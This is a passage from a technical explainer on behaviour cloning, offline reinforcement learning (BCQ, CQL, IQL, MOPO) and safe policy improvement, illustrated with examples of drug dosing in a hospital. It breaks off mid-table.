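None of this covers a dose that can take any value. When the doctor gives 4.20 units, the clone might give 4.19, and the two never agree exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that such small differences can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

They illustrate the idea with a single number $x$, the deviation from the normal course, which changes by

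$$x_{t+1}=\xi\rho\,x_t+u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the correction, $\rho$ is a known number above 1, and $\xi$ is either +1 or −1. The expert knows the sign of $\xi$ and keeps $x$ at zero, so the records contain no deviations and a learner cannot infer the sign from them. Near zero, any smooth policy is roughly $u=kx$. Each step then multiplies the deviation by $k+\rho$ or $k-\rho$, depending on the sign. Whatever $k$ is, one of these factors has size at least $\rho$. With $\rho=1.05$, an error that grows by a factor of $\rho$ per step grows about 130-fold in 100 steps.

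That system is unstable if left alone, so difficulty is expected. The main theorem is more worrying because it covers systems that damp disturbances by themselves. Two such systems can behave identically in the states the expert visits, yet the correction that works for one destabilises the other. In a simulation of this case, random actions did better than every learned policy. The cloned policy also performed worse as training continued, even though its error on held-out expert data fell.

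The theorem covers the worst case for a learner that has only the expert's data and does not know how the system responds. It also assumes that the policy is smooth, uses only the current state, and has no randomness that varies with the state. If the system may be unstable without control, the result holds for every kind of policy and every algorithm that learns only from the expert's data, including offline reinforcement learning. However, ordinary cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual course.

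Dividing the dose into levels makes exact agreement possible again, but the rounding errors can compound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) proves that the damage from rounding grows only polynomially with the length of the task if the system is stable and the policy's probabilities change smoothly with the state.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that never let the clone control the system during training. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before looking again. In a system that settles by itself, this gives errors time to fade before the policy reacts to them. The total error then stays within a constant multiple of the error on the expert's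 data, and fairly short chunks are enough. The guarantee does not hold if the policy predicts several actions but uses only the first.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that nearly every large robot-policy project uses action chunks, but they explain the benefit differently. On 90 simulated tasks, they could best predict a human's action from what was visible ten steps earlier, and policies that acted on these delayed observations did as well as chunking. They also found that a chunked policy behaves like a group of models with different delays, which makes it more robust. Whichever explanation is right, chunks suit a robot arm whose low-level controller keeps it steady. A patient in shock doesn't stabilize without treatment, and a policy committed to a four-hour chunk would not respond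 to a sudden fall in blood pressure.

*Perturbed demonstrations* work for unstable systems too. The expert chooses each action, and a machine adds a small random error to some of them as it carries them out. The data record the expert's intended actions, so they show how the expert corrects small deviations. Zhang and colleagues prove that one round of such data is enough if the system and the expert's policy are smooth and the expert reliably brings the system back. Some demonstrations have to stay unperturbed, or the noise may introduce a drift into the policy.

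A hospital could add random errors to doses only within a range already known to be harmless, since larger errors would be exploration. But its records contain accidental errors, such as a pump set to 4 units when the doctor ordered 6. Although the training set normally contains the dose given, a cloned policy should learn from the 6 units ordered, because that was the doctor's decision.

An analyst can use the same accidents to detect the problem, by finding patients who drifted off the usual course and comparing the clone's corrections with the doctors'. If there is a simulator, the analyst can also start the clone slightly off a recorded course and see whether it moves back toward that course or further from it.

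### Copying a symptom of the decision

A clone can also predict the expert well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded braking very well, but on the road the light stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone fails to brake for a pedestrian. Unlike the unrecorded factor that confounded the hospital records, the true cause here is in the data, but the clone relies on something correlated with it.

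More information can therefore make a cloned policy worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game GTA V that compared two driving policies, one with access to the car's past positions and one without. The policy with past positions predicted held-out human driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83, compared with 0.99 for the other. But it covered 145 units of distance, compared with 269, and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4, although the collision counts varied a lot.

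In drug dosing, a clone can learn to simply repeat the previous dose. If doctors leave the dose unchanged in 90% of hours, a clone that always repeats it is 90% accurate but never responds to the patient's condition. Researchers call this the copycat problem. One way to detect it is to measure accuracy only in the hours when the doctor changed the dose. Another is to alter one entry on a chart, such as the previous dose, and check whether the clone's answer changes. A doctor who sees both versions can judge whether it should.

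de Haan and colleagues turn a similar test into a remedy. They train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs, then find the right subset by running the candidate policies or by asking the expert about states where the candidates disagree most. Running them is exploration. Questions to the expert are acceptable, but the published method finds its states by running a mixture of the candidates, so a hospital would have to choose charts from its records instead.

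Other fixes are narrower. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a fix for the copycat problem that needs only recorded data. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the human looked to direct the clone to the relevant parts of an image. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) removes misleading inputs without asking the expert anything, but it requires someone to set the system's starting state, which is possible with a robot and not with a patient. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), nobody has shown that a fix for one form of causal confusion works on another. For now, it seems wise to give the clone only inputs that doctors say they use, and to test the previous dose separately.

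### Bad averages and bad examples

Suppose half the doctors treat patients in a certain state with a full dose of drug A, and the other half with a full dose of drug B. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, half a dose of each, which no doctor chose and which may be too weak to work. Similarly, if some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the average path goes straight into it.

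The logarithmic loss over separate treatments avoids this averaging, because the model can give each treatment a probability of 50%. For continuous actions, designers use models that can represent distributions with several peaks, such as diffusion models, which build an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. Lazzati and colleagues report that diffusion policies rarely show several distinct peaks in practice, so averaging may be a smaller problem in robotics than people assume. An easy test for averaging is to list the clone's treatments in each kind of state and look for any that the doctors almost never gave.

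A good clone also copies the expert's bad habits, because a common mistake is as easy to learn as a common good decision. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues is only relative to the expert, who may be good or bad. Low prediction error doesn't rule out copied mistakes, so someone has to compare the clone's choices with treatment guidelines or ask senior doctors to review them without knowing who made them. Medical records also include decisions to stop treating dying patients, which a clone may copy in patients who could live.

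Whether deleting poor trajectories before cloning improves the policy depends heavily on what counts as poor. In the earlier example of 200 patients, the high dose raised everyone's risk of death, but doctors gave it mostly to strong patients. Keeping only survivors leaves 72 patients on the high dose and 58 on the low one. This makes the clone worse by raising the harmful dose's share of the training data from 50% to 55%. It also removes many of the sickest patients, for whom examples are already scarce. Filtering is safer when it removes identifiable errors, such as a dose that broke the ward's protocol by mistake, regardless of the patient's outcome. Methods that use the reward to choose between recorded actions can improve the policy more than filtering does when the data are varied enough.

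*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the expert's aims by looking for a reward function that would explain the recorded choices, then finds a policy that maximises it. In principle this could correct the expert's occasional slips, because they don't fit those aims. But finding the policy requires knowing how the system responds to actions, and Foster and colleagues note that the known improvements over cloning on long tasks come when the learner knows this or can interact with the system. A hospital can offer neither, and the exponential lower bound from Simchowitz and colleagues applies to inverse methods that use only the expert's records.

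## Offline reinforcement learning: improving on the recorded behaviour

Offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards and next states in the training set, which cloning ignores. It can therefore combine parts of different patients' treatments into a course of treatment that is better than any of the originals.

Suppose two patients have matching charts on admission and matching charts 24 hours later. The reward is one point for every hour at the target pressure.

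| Patient | Day 1 | Points | Day 2 | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low dose | 20 | High dose | 6 | 26 |
| B | High dose | 8 | Low dose | 18 | 26 |

A clone gives each dose half the time and averages 26 points. Cloning only the best patients doesn't help, because both patients scored 26. Q-learning, the standard method for finding the best policy, starts from day 2 and works backwards. On day 2 the low dose is worth 18 points and the high dose 6, so the best a patient can expect from that day is 18. The low dose on day 1 is therefore worth 20 + 18 = 38 points, although patient A earned only 6 points on day 2. Giving the low dose on both days scores 12 points more than either record.

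Like the earlier example of Dr A and Dr B, this relies on the Markov assumption. It also requires data from many patients at each step, since one patient's 18 good hours could be luck.

### Why ordinary Q-learning fails on fixed data

Working backwards means repeating one update over all the rows:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The maximum runs over every possible dose in the next state, including doses that no doctor gave there. A neural network's values for those doses are guesses based on other doses and other patients. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the resulting mistake *extrapolation error*.

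The guesses lead to overestimates even if they are right on average. Suppose ten doses are equally good, with a true value of 0, and each estimate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The update uses the largest of the ten estimates, which is 1.54 on average, so it values the next state about 1.5 too highly. The update one step earlier copies this error and adds its own. If every state has the same noise, each update turns an overestimate of $b$ into $\gamma(b+1.54)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the overestimate is about 15 after ten updates and 97 after a hundred, and it levels off at 152. If survival is worth 100 points, the learner then predicts scores higher than any patient can reach.

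Maximisation also favours the doses with the least data. Suppose all ten doses are equally good, but doctors have given nine of them so often that the noise in their estimates is only 0.1, while the noise for the tenth is still 1. The learner then chooses the tenth dose about 44% of the time, and when it does, it overrates that dose by about 0.9 on average.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the failure on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two copies of DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, side by side on identical data. One copy controlled the robot and generated the data, and the other only learned from it. The passive copy did much worse in every trial. When the data came from an expert, the passive learner overrated actions the expert did not take and soon moved to them, and its value estimates diverged. A large, deliberately varied dataset didn't solve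 the problem. Only the active copy could try the actions it overrated and correct its estimates.

### Keeping the policy near the recorded actions

The most direct remedy is to take the maximum only over actions that appear in the data $\mathcal D$. In a table of states and actions, with learning rate $\eta$, the update becomes

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a':\,(s',a')\in\mathcal D}Q(s',a')\Big)$$

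Fujimoto and colleagues proved that if an action always has the same result in a given state and the records are complete trajectories, this method finds the best policy that uses only recorded state–action pairs. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. Patients respond less predictably, so one patient who survives a reckless dose by luck is enough for the method to permit that dose and give it a high value.

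With dozens of measurements per state, almost no state appears twice, so the list of recorded actions has to be estimated. The full algorithm, batch-constrained deep Q-learning or BCQ, does this in three steps:

1. A generative model trained on the records proposes $n$ actions that look plausible in the current state.
2. A second network shifts each proposal by at most $\Phi$ to raise its value.
3. The policy takes the proposal with the highest Q-value.

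BCQ trains two Q-networks and moves both towards the target

$$r+\gamma\max_i\Big[\lambda\min_{j=1,2}Q_j(s',a_i)+(1-\lambda)\max_{j=1,2}Q_j(s',a_i)\Big]$$

The networks' estimates tend to differ where data are scarce, so a $\lambda$ near 1 makes the learner cautious there. The user chooses $n$, $\Phi$ and $\lambda$. With $n=1$ and $\Phi=0$, the result is close to cloning; as $n$ and $\Phi$ grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. The method assumes that the generative model correctly identifies the actions the data support. If it proposes a dose that doctors would not have given, extrapolation error returns.

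Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the generative model. Their TD3+BC takes an existing algorithm, TD3, and adds a cloning term to the step that trains the policy:

$$\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\alpha}{\text{average of }|Q|}$$

For a single recorded action, if $Q$ rises by $g$ per unit of action, the policy moves $\lambda g/2$ away from the recorded action. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2.5, the published default, and the average $|Q|$ is 100, so $\lambda$ is 0.025. If $g$ is 8, the policy moves 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

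The user chooses $\alpha$. Values of 2 and 3 performed about equally well in the paper's tests, while 1 (more imitation) and 4 (more reinforcement learning) did worse on some tasks. The method assumes that actions close to the recorded ones are safe to evaluate and the average recorded action is a sensible one to stay near. The squared penalty also has cloning's problem of averaging two different treatments.

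Fujimoto and Gu also found that the performance of policies trained offline, by their own method and by the others they tested, varied widely from one episode to the next, while a policy trained by trial and error was steady. The average score doesn't show this variation, so a hospital could see a good average from an offline policy and still have some patients do very badly.

### Lowering the values of unfamiliar actions

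Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, leaves the policy free and changes the values. It comes from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The Q-network minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $y$ is the usual target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so the first term pushes down whichever actions look best. The second term pushes up the actions that doctors actually chose.

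The effect is easiest to see in a table with a separate value for each action. Let $\mu(a|s)$ be the probability that a policy favouring high Q-values would choose action $a$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\Big(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}-1\Big)$$

With $\alpha=1$, CQL lowers its value estimate by 9 points for a dose that the new policy would choose half the time but doctors chose 5% of the time. It raises the estimate by half a point for a dose that the new policy would choose 40% of the time and doctors chose 80% of the time, so it can overrate a common dose. The theorem guarantees only that, if $\alpha$ is large enough, the average estimate over the policy's own choices is, with high probability, no higher than the policy's true value.

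It is hard to choose $\alpha$. The value needed shrinks as records accumulate, but its formula contains constants that nobody knows for a real ward. If $\alpha$ is too small, extrapolation error returns, and if it is too large, the policy stays close to current practice even where the data support something better.

### Learning without evaluating untried actions

Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, never asks the network about an action outside the data while it learns values. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replaced the maximum with an *expectile*, a kind of average that gives more weight to errors on one side. A second network $V(s)$ learns to minimise

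$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\,|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big],\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

With $\tau=0.5$ this gives the ordinary mean. As $\tau$ approaches 1, it approaches the value of the best recorded action. Suppose half the patients in a state got a dose worth 0 and half got a dose worth 10. Then $V$ is 5 for $\tau=0.5$, 9 for $\tau=0.9$ and 9.9 for $\tau=0.99$. If only one patient in ten got the good dose, $\tau=0.9$ gives 5 and $\tau=0.99$ gives 9.2. The user has to choose $\tau$, and a high $\tau$ makes training harder.

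The Q-network then minimises $(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2$. This ordinary squared error averages over the outcomes of different patients given the same dose. Without a separate $V$, the expectile would also favour lucky outcomes, and a dose that usually fails could get a high value from one patient who recovered anyway.

Finally, IQL trains the policy by weighted cloning, maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi(a|s)\big]$$

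The user also chooses $\beta$. With $\beta=3$, a recorded dose that is one point better than $V$ counts about 20 times as much as one that equals $V$. Kostrikov and colleagues used $\tau=0.9$ and $\beta=10$ for mazes, and $\tau=0.7$ and $\beta=3$ for walking robots. IQL assumes that good actions occur often enough in the data for the expectile to reflect them. A smooth policy network can still produce an action between two recorded ones, because IQL avoids unrecorded actions only when learning the values.

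A simpler alternative is to estimate the values of the behaviour policy and improve on it once. That would be enough for the two patients above, but not when good actions are rare. Kostrikov and colleagues compared this one-step method with IQL in a U-shaped maze, using data from one ideal trajectory and 99 random ones. The one-step method valued each square by the reward expected if the random movement continued, so the values fell to almost zero a short way from the goal and the policy was poor. IQL propagated the reward back through the maze and found a much better route.

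### Penalising uncertainty in a learned model

The methods so far keep the policy near recorded actions. Model-based offline policy optimisation, or MOPO, can go further. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, trained several neural networks to predict the next state and reward, and let the policy practise on short simulated trajectories that start from recorded states. Each simulated step earns

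$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts. Suppose a familiar dose has a predicted reward of 4 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and an unusual dose has 5 with an uncertainty of 2. With $\lambda=1$ they score 3.8 and 3, so the familiar dose wins. With $\lambda=0.3$ they score 3.94 and 4.4, and the policy tries the unusual one.

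If $u$ is never smaller than the model's true error, as the proof assumes, then for a suitable $\lambda$ the policy never scores higher in the penalised simulation than in reality. But the $u$ that MOPO uses in practice is a heuristic without this guarantee, so the user has to set $\lambda$ by judgement. This $u$ can be too small, because several networks trained on the same records can make the same error with high confidence.

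MOPO can learn behaviour that is absent from its data. Yu and colleagues took data from a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the reward to favour jumping. The best recorded trajectory scored 1,809 under the new reward and MOPO scored 4,017, while none of the model-free offline methods passed 1,070. A hospital that forbids untested treatments could not use such new behaviour. On running data from a single half-trained policy, MOPO often did worse than the model-free methods, probably because such data contain too few different actions to train a good model. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the dataset contains it. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses the same kind of penalty as MOPO to train policies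 for real robots.

### What pessimism can guarantee

CQL and MOPO are both forms of *pessimism*, valuing actions at a low estimate where the data about them are thin. A short argument shows why this works. Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be an estimate of a policy's value that is never too high, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest estimate. Then for any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \hat J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi)$$

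so $\hat\pi$ falls short of $\pi$ by at most $J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)$, the amount by which the estimate undervalues $\pi$. If the records cover the states and actions that $\pi$ would produce, that amount is small. It doesn't matter how badly the method undervalues all the other policies. Pessimism therefore competes with every policy that the data cover, including one that no doctor has followed from start to finish. The recorded behaviour is itself well covered, which is the starting point for guarantees relative to the current policy.

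Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, put a number on coverage. For each state and action, divide the share of time the best policy spends there by its share of the records. The largest ratio is $C^*$, and it equals 1 if the best policy produced the data. If the total reward is at most 1, a pessimistic algorithm falls short of the best policy by at most about

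$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|\mathcal S|H}{N}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, $N$ the number of recorded decisions and $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective length of the task. If the best policy spends 10% of its time on a state and dose that make up 0.1% of the records, $C^*$ is at least 100, and the same guarantee takes 100 times the data. If the records lack that dose altogether, $C^*$ is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

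No algorithm can determine from the records alone whether an untried action is better or worse than the recorded ones. For example, two hospitals might have identical records and never have given a certain dose. In the first, the dose would save 10 more patients in every 100, and in the second it would kill 10 more. An algorithm gets the same data from both, so it must give the dose with the same probability $p$. Compared with the best choice, it loses an average of $10(1-p)$ patients per 100 in the first hospital and $10p$ in the second. These losses add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, however many records of other doses there are.

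Long treatments make coverage harder. Suppose doctors choose between two doses 20 times, a patient recovers only if all 20 choices are correct, and the recorded doctors in effect chose by coin toss. About one patient in a million would receive the correct dose every time. A hospital's 10,000 records would have roughly a 1% chance of including even one such patient.

Kumar and colleagues proved that even with perfect coverage, when the best policy produced all the data, any learner can fall short of that policy by around $|\mathcal S|H/N$ in the worst case, because the records will lack some states that come up later. Since $N$ counts decisions and a patient contributes roughly $H$ of them, this shortfall is about the number of states divided by the number of patients. Cloning already achieves this bound, up to logarithmic factors.

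Pessimism also does not correct for confounding. In the earlier example of 200 patients, 100 received the harmful high dose. That is enough data to keep the penalty small, so every method in this section would recommend the high dose.

### When cloning is the better choice

Offline reinforcement learning therefore has no advantage over cloning when the expert data is perfect and nothing more is known about the task. Kumar and colleagues identified three situations where it does have an advantage.

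If new patients arrive in a different mix of states from the one in the records, the rewards can help the learner choose well in states that the expert rarely saw.

The task may also have few *critical states*, in which only a small set of actions is good enough. A robot crossing a wide room can take many routes, but it has to steer precisely through the doorway. In the open room, an offline reinforcement learner can use the rewards to learn that many actions are good enough, while a clone still tries to match the expert's exact choice. Offline reinforcement learning loses this advantage on a cliff edge, where every step is critical. Treating a patient in severe shock may also involve mostly critical states.

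The third situation is a long task with noisy data. Records that include mistakes also show what happened next, and so how to recover. Under a coverage condition, the shortfall of offline learning on noisy data grows with $\sqrt H$, where $H$ is the task length, while that of cloning on the same amount of expert data grows with $H$. In tests by Kumar and colleagues on three simulated robot-arm tasks, cloning a scripted expert succeeded 15–33% of the time, while CQL trained on datasets of the same size that included failed attempts succeeded 86–92% of the time. A hospital can't make errors on purpose to collect such data, so it would have to rely on those already in its records.

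These wins took careful tuning. On expert data from a medium-sized maze, CQL without tuning reached the goal 21% of the time, against 53% for cloning. Tuning it with only the recorded data raised this to 56%. On human demonstrations of opening a door, cloning scored 86% and tuned CQL 79%, a gap within the margin of error. Choosing settings without trials is hard, and a team that can't do the tuning may well be better off with a clone.

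The type of data mattered just as much in older tests. In 2021, Kostrikov and colleagues compared methods on D4RL, then the standard benchmark. On walking tasks whose data included many near-perfect trajectories, cloning the best 10% of trajectories scored 666 points in total and IQL scored 692. In mazes that a simulated four-legged robot could solve only by joining parts of different trajectories, cloning scored 134 and IQL scored 378.

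### How the methods compare now

According to *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026), the standard D4RL tasks have been saturated since 2024. Researchers have largely moved to OGBench, a harder set of simulated robot tasks. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) reports that some OGBench datasets contain coherent, near-expert behaviour, some can be solved only by joining segments of recorded behaviour, and others are noisy. Many papers use a version of OGBench with ordinary rewards, in which each environment has five goals and each goal counts as a separate task.

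*Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a four-legged robot's success rates in two mazes, averaged over the five goals.

| Method | Large maze | Giant maze |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 11% | 0% |
| IQL | 53% | 4% |
| FQL | 79% | 9% |
| ReBRAC | 81% | 26% |
| ALBUM, the paper's own method | 90% | 28% |

Flow Q-learning (FQL) is a newer method that keeps the policy close to a flow model, which can represent several distinct ways of acting in the same state. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combined TD3+BC with later design improvements to create ReBRAC, which still beats several more elaborate methods. The large maze is nearly solved, but results in the giant maze are erratic. ALBUM reached one goal there 76% of the time and never reached another.

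Progress on handling objects has been faster. On four tasks in which a robot arm moves two cubes, *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) reports average success rates of 7% for IQL, 31% for FQL and 74% for its own method. On the hardest of the four, no method exceeded 30%.

Cloning still sometimes outperforms methods that learn values. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports that, in a maze where a simulated point has to reach any goal it is given, a cloning method succeeded 71% of the time and the best method that learns values succeeded 50% of the time.

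A hospital should discount all these figures, because the researchers could test their policies in the simulator. The 74% comes from the best version of each policy found during training. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reaches 86–98% on four of the large-maze goals, chose its settings by performance on one task in each group. Either kind of selection would mean trying several policies on patients if done on a ward. The benchmarks also include no safety constraints, which need separate methods.

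More data alone doesn't solve the hardest tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion recorded steps per task, 1,000 times the usual amount, with good coverage. They tested cloning with a flow model, IQL and two other standard methods on four long tasks. None solved all four, and all failed completely at a task with eight cubes. Networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but were not enough.

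They blame the length of the tasks, because each update passes on the errors of the one before it. To test this, they built a combination lock in which one wrong choice sends the learner back to the start. As the lock got longer, from 256 steps to 4,096, ordinary Q-learning deteriorated faster than a version that looked 64 steps ahead in each update. That version adds up the recorded rewards for $n$ steps and only then uses an estimate:

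$$r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n-1}+\gamma^n\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+n},a')$$

In the earlier example with ten equally good doses, covering 100 hours in one-hour updates produced an overestimate of 97, while ten-hour updates reduced it to about 9. Methods that shorten the task this way did much better in Park and colleagues' experiments. Their method, SHARSA, which also shortens the task for the policy, generally did best.

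The drawback is that the recorded rewards reflect what the doctors did next. Over two days, both patients in the opening example scored 26, so a two-day update would value both first-day doses at 26 and miss the better combination of doses. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) uses this bias towards recorded behaviour. It combines multi-step updates with CQL. Together these keep the policy near the data with less pessimism, and the paper reports consistent gains over one-step methods on D4RL.

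Hospitals can also shorten the task by preparing the data with one row per real decision. This reduces the number of updates without the harm of wide time bins.

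## Making sure the new policy is no worse than the old one

Even a pessimistic method can return a policy that is worse than the doctors, because the records were unlucky or somebody chose a setting badly. A hospital therefore needs a rule for deciding when to replace its current policy, the *baseline policy* $\pi_b$. In *safe policy improvement*, a procedure has to turn the records into a new policy $\pi_{\text{new}}$ that satisfies

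$$\Pr\big(J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ J(\pi_b)-\zeta\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

where $\zeta$ is the loss the hospital will tolerate and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a larger one.

The probability is over which records happen to be collected. If many hospitals with similar patients ran the procedure on their own data with $\delta=0.05$, no more than about 5% of them should end up with a policy that falls short by more than $\zeta$. The formula does not limit the chance that a particular patient is harmed.

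The margin $\zeta$ allows the new policy to be slightly worse than the baseline. Suppose 80% of patients survive under the baseline and $\zeta$ is 2 percentage points. A policy with 78% survival then counts as a safe improvement, although 20 more patients per 1,000 die. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call $\zeta$ a slack parameter and note that the new policy may not improve on the baseline. If each year's policy becomes the next year's baseline, survival can fall by 10 points over five updates without breaking the rule, so it is better to keep comparing with the original baseline.

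### Testing a candidate on separate records

One solution treats the new policy like a drug that has to pass a trial, except that the trial uses old records. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, proceed as follows:

1. Put a fifth of the recorded trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate policy that looks good and seems likely to pass the test.
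3. From the test set, compute a lower bound that is below the candidate's true value with probability at least $1-\delta$.
4. If the bound reaches the required minimum, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the hospital keeps its old policy.

*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) computes the bound by giving more weight to recorded trajectories that the candidate would have been likely to produce.

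The search for a policy must not use the test set, because a test that wrongly passes 5% of bad policies offers little protection when many are tried. With 20 bad candidates and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A team has the same problem if it gets "No Solution Found", adjusts its algorithm and tries again on the same test records.

Repeated updates raise the risk too. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) shows that the chance of ever accepting a bad policy over $k$ rounds is at most $k\delta$, correcting the 2015 paper's limit of $2\delta$ for any number of rounds. With $\delta=0.05$, ten yearly updates could carry a total risk of up to 50%. A hospital that wants to keep the risk over the whole decade to 5% can use $\delta=0.005$ each year.

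The amount of data needed depends on how the analyst computes the bound. A concentration inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but its bound is very conservative. In a test on skewed artificial data, it made no errors in 100,000 trials, although its confidence level allowed an error rate of 5%. A t-test or a bootstrap, which resamples the data to see how much the average varies, gives a tighter bound that is only approximately valid. On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to climb a hill, the concentration inequality produced improvements from 900 trajectories. A version of the method that used the bootstrap, repeatedly updating the policy and collecting new data, began improving after as few as 50. The share of wrongly accepted policies stayed below 0.6% with every type of bound.

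With few records, the search often finds a candidate that looks excellent in training and then fails. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the candidate with the old policy. If the old policy gives a dose 40% of the time and the mixture is half and half, the new probability must be between 20% and 70%. Limiting the change this way reduced the number of trajectories needed from 900 to 400.

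### Choosing what must not get worse

The reward may not be what a hospital most wants to protect. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the acceptance test to any harm that the user can measure. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a function $g$ that is positive when a policy is unacceptable, and the algorithm $a$, given data $D$, must satisfy

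$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

For a sequence of decisions, $g$ can be the increase in some harm compared with the current policy. The user needs to know how to recognise the harm in a record, but not which policies cause it. The user can set several constraints, each with its own $\delta$.

The researchers tried this on insulin doses before meals, using a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The dose followed a common formula:

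$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{glucose}-\text{target}}{CF}+\frac{\text{carbohydrates}}{CR}$$

$CF$ and $CR$ have to suit the patient. If $CR$ is too small, the patient gets too much insulin and glucose can fall dangerously low. A doctor was assumed to have given a range for each number, and the simulated patient used a different random pair from those ranges every day. The algorithm chose among 27 narrower ranges. The reward penalised both high and low glucose, and a separate constraint required 95% confidence that low glucose would not get worse.

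Because there were only 27 candidates, the algorithm tested all of them on the same data and made each test stricter to keep the total chance of error at about 5%. This correction replaces the separate test set when the list of candidates is short and fixed in advance.

In 200 trials with up to a year of data, the Seldonian algorithm never chose a policy that made low glucose worse. It sometimes found an improvement after one month and always did after five. The same algorithm without the constraint often made low glucose worse when it had little data, even though its reward penalised low glucose. The constrained policies increased the time spent with high glucose, which the constraint did not cover. With a constraint on high glucose instead, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial. This was correct, since each of the 27 candidates either broke the constraint or lowered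 the expected reward.

The guarantee was for one person, which is stronger than a claim about the average patient. But it needed weeks of that person's data, and few patients stay in intensive care that long. The data also came from deliberately varying the doses, which a hospital that forbids exploration can't do.

### Copying the baseline where records are few

An acceptance test approves or rejects a whole policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB; Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) instead decides separately for each state and action whether the new policy may depart from the baseline. SPIBB first counts how often each action appears in each state in the data. If the count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. The remaining probability in that state goes to the action with the highest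 Q-value among those that meet the threshold.

Here is one state with a threshold of 5.

| Dose | Records | Baseline probability | Estimated Q-value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
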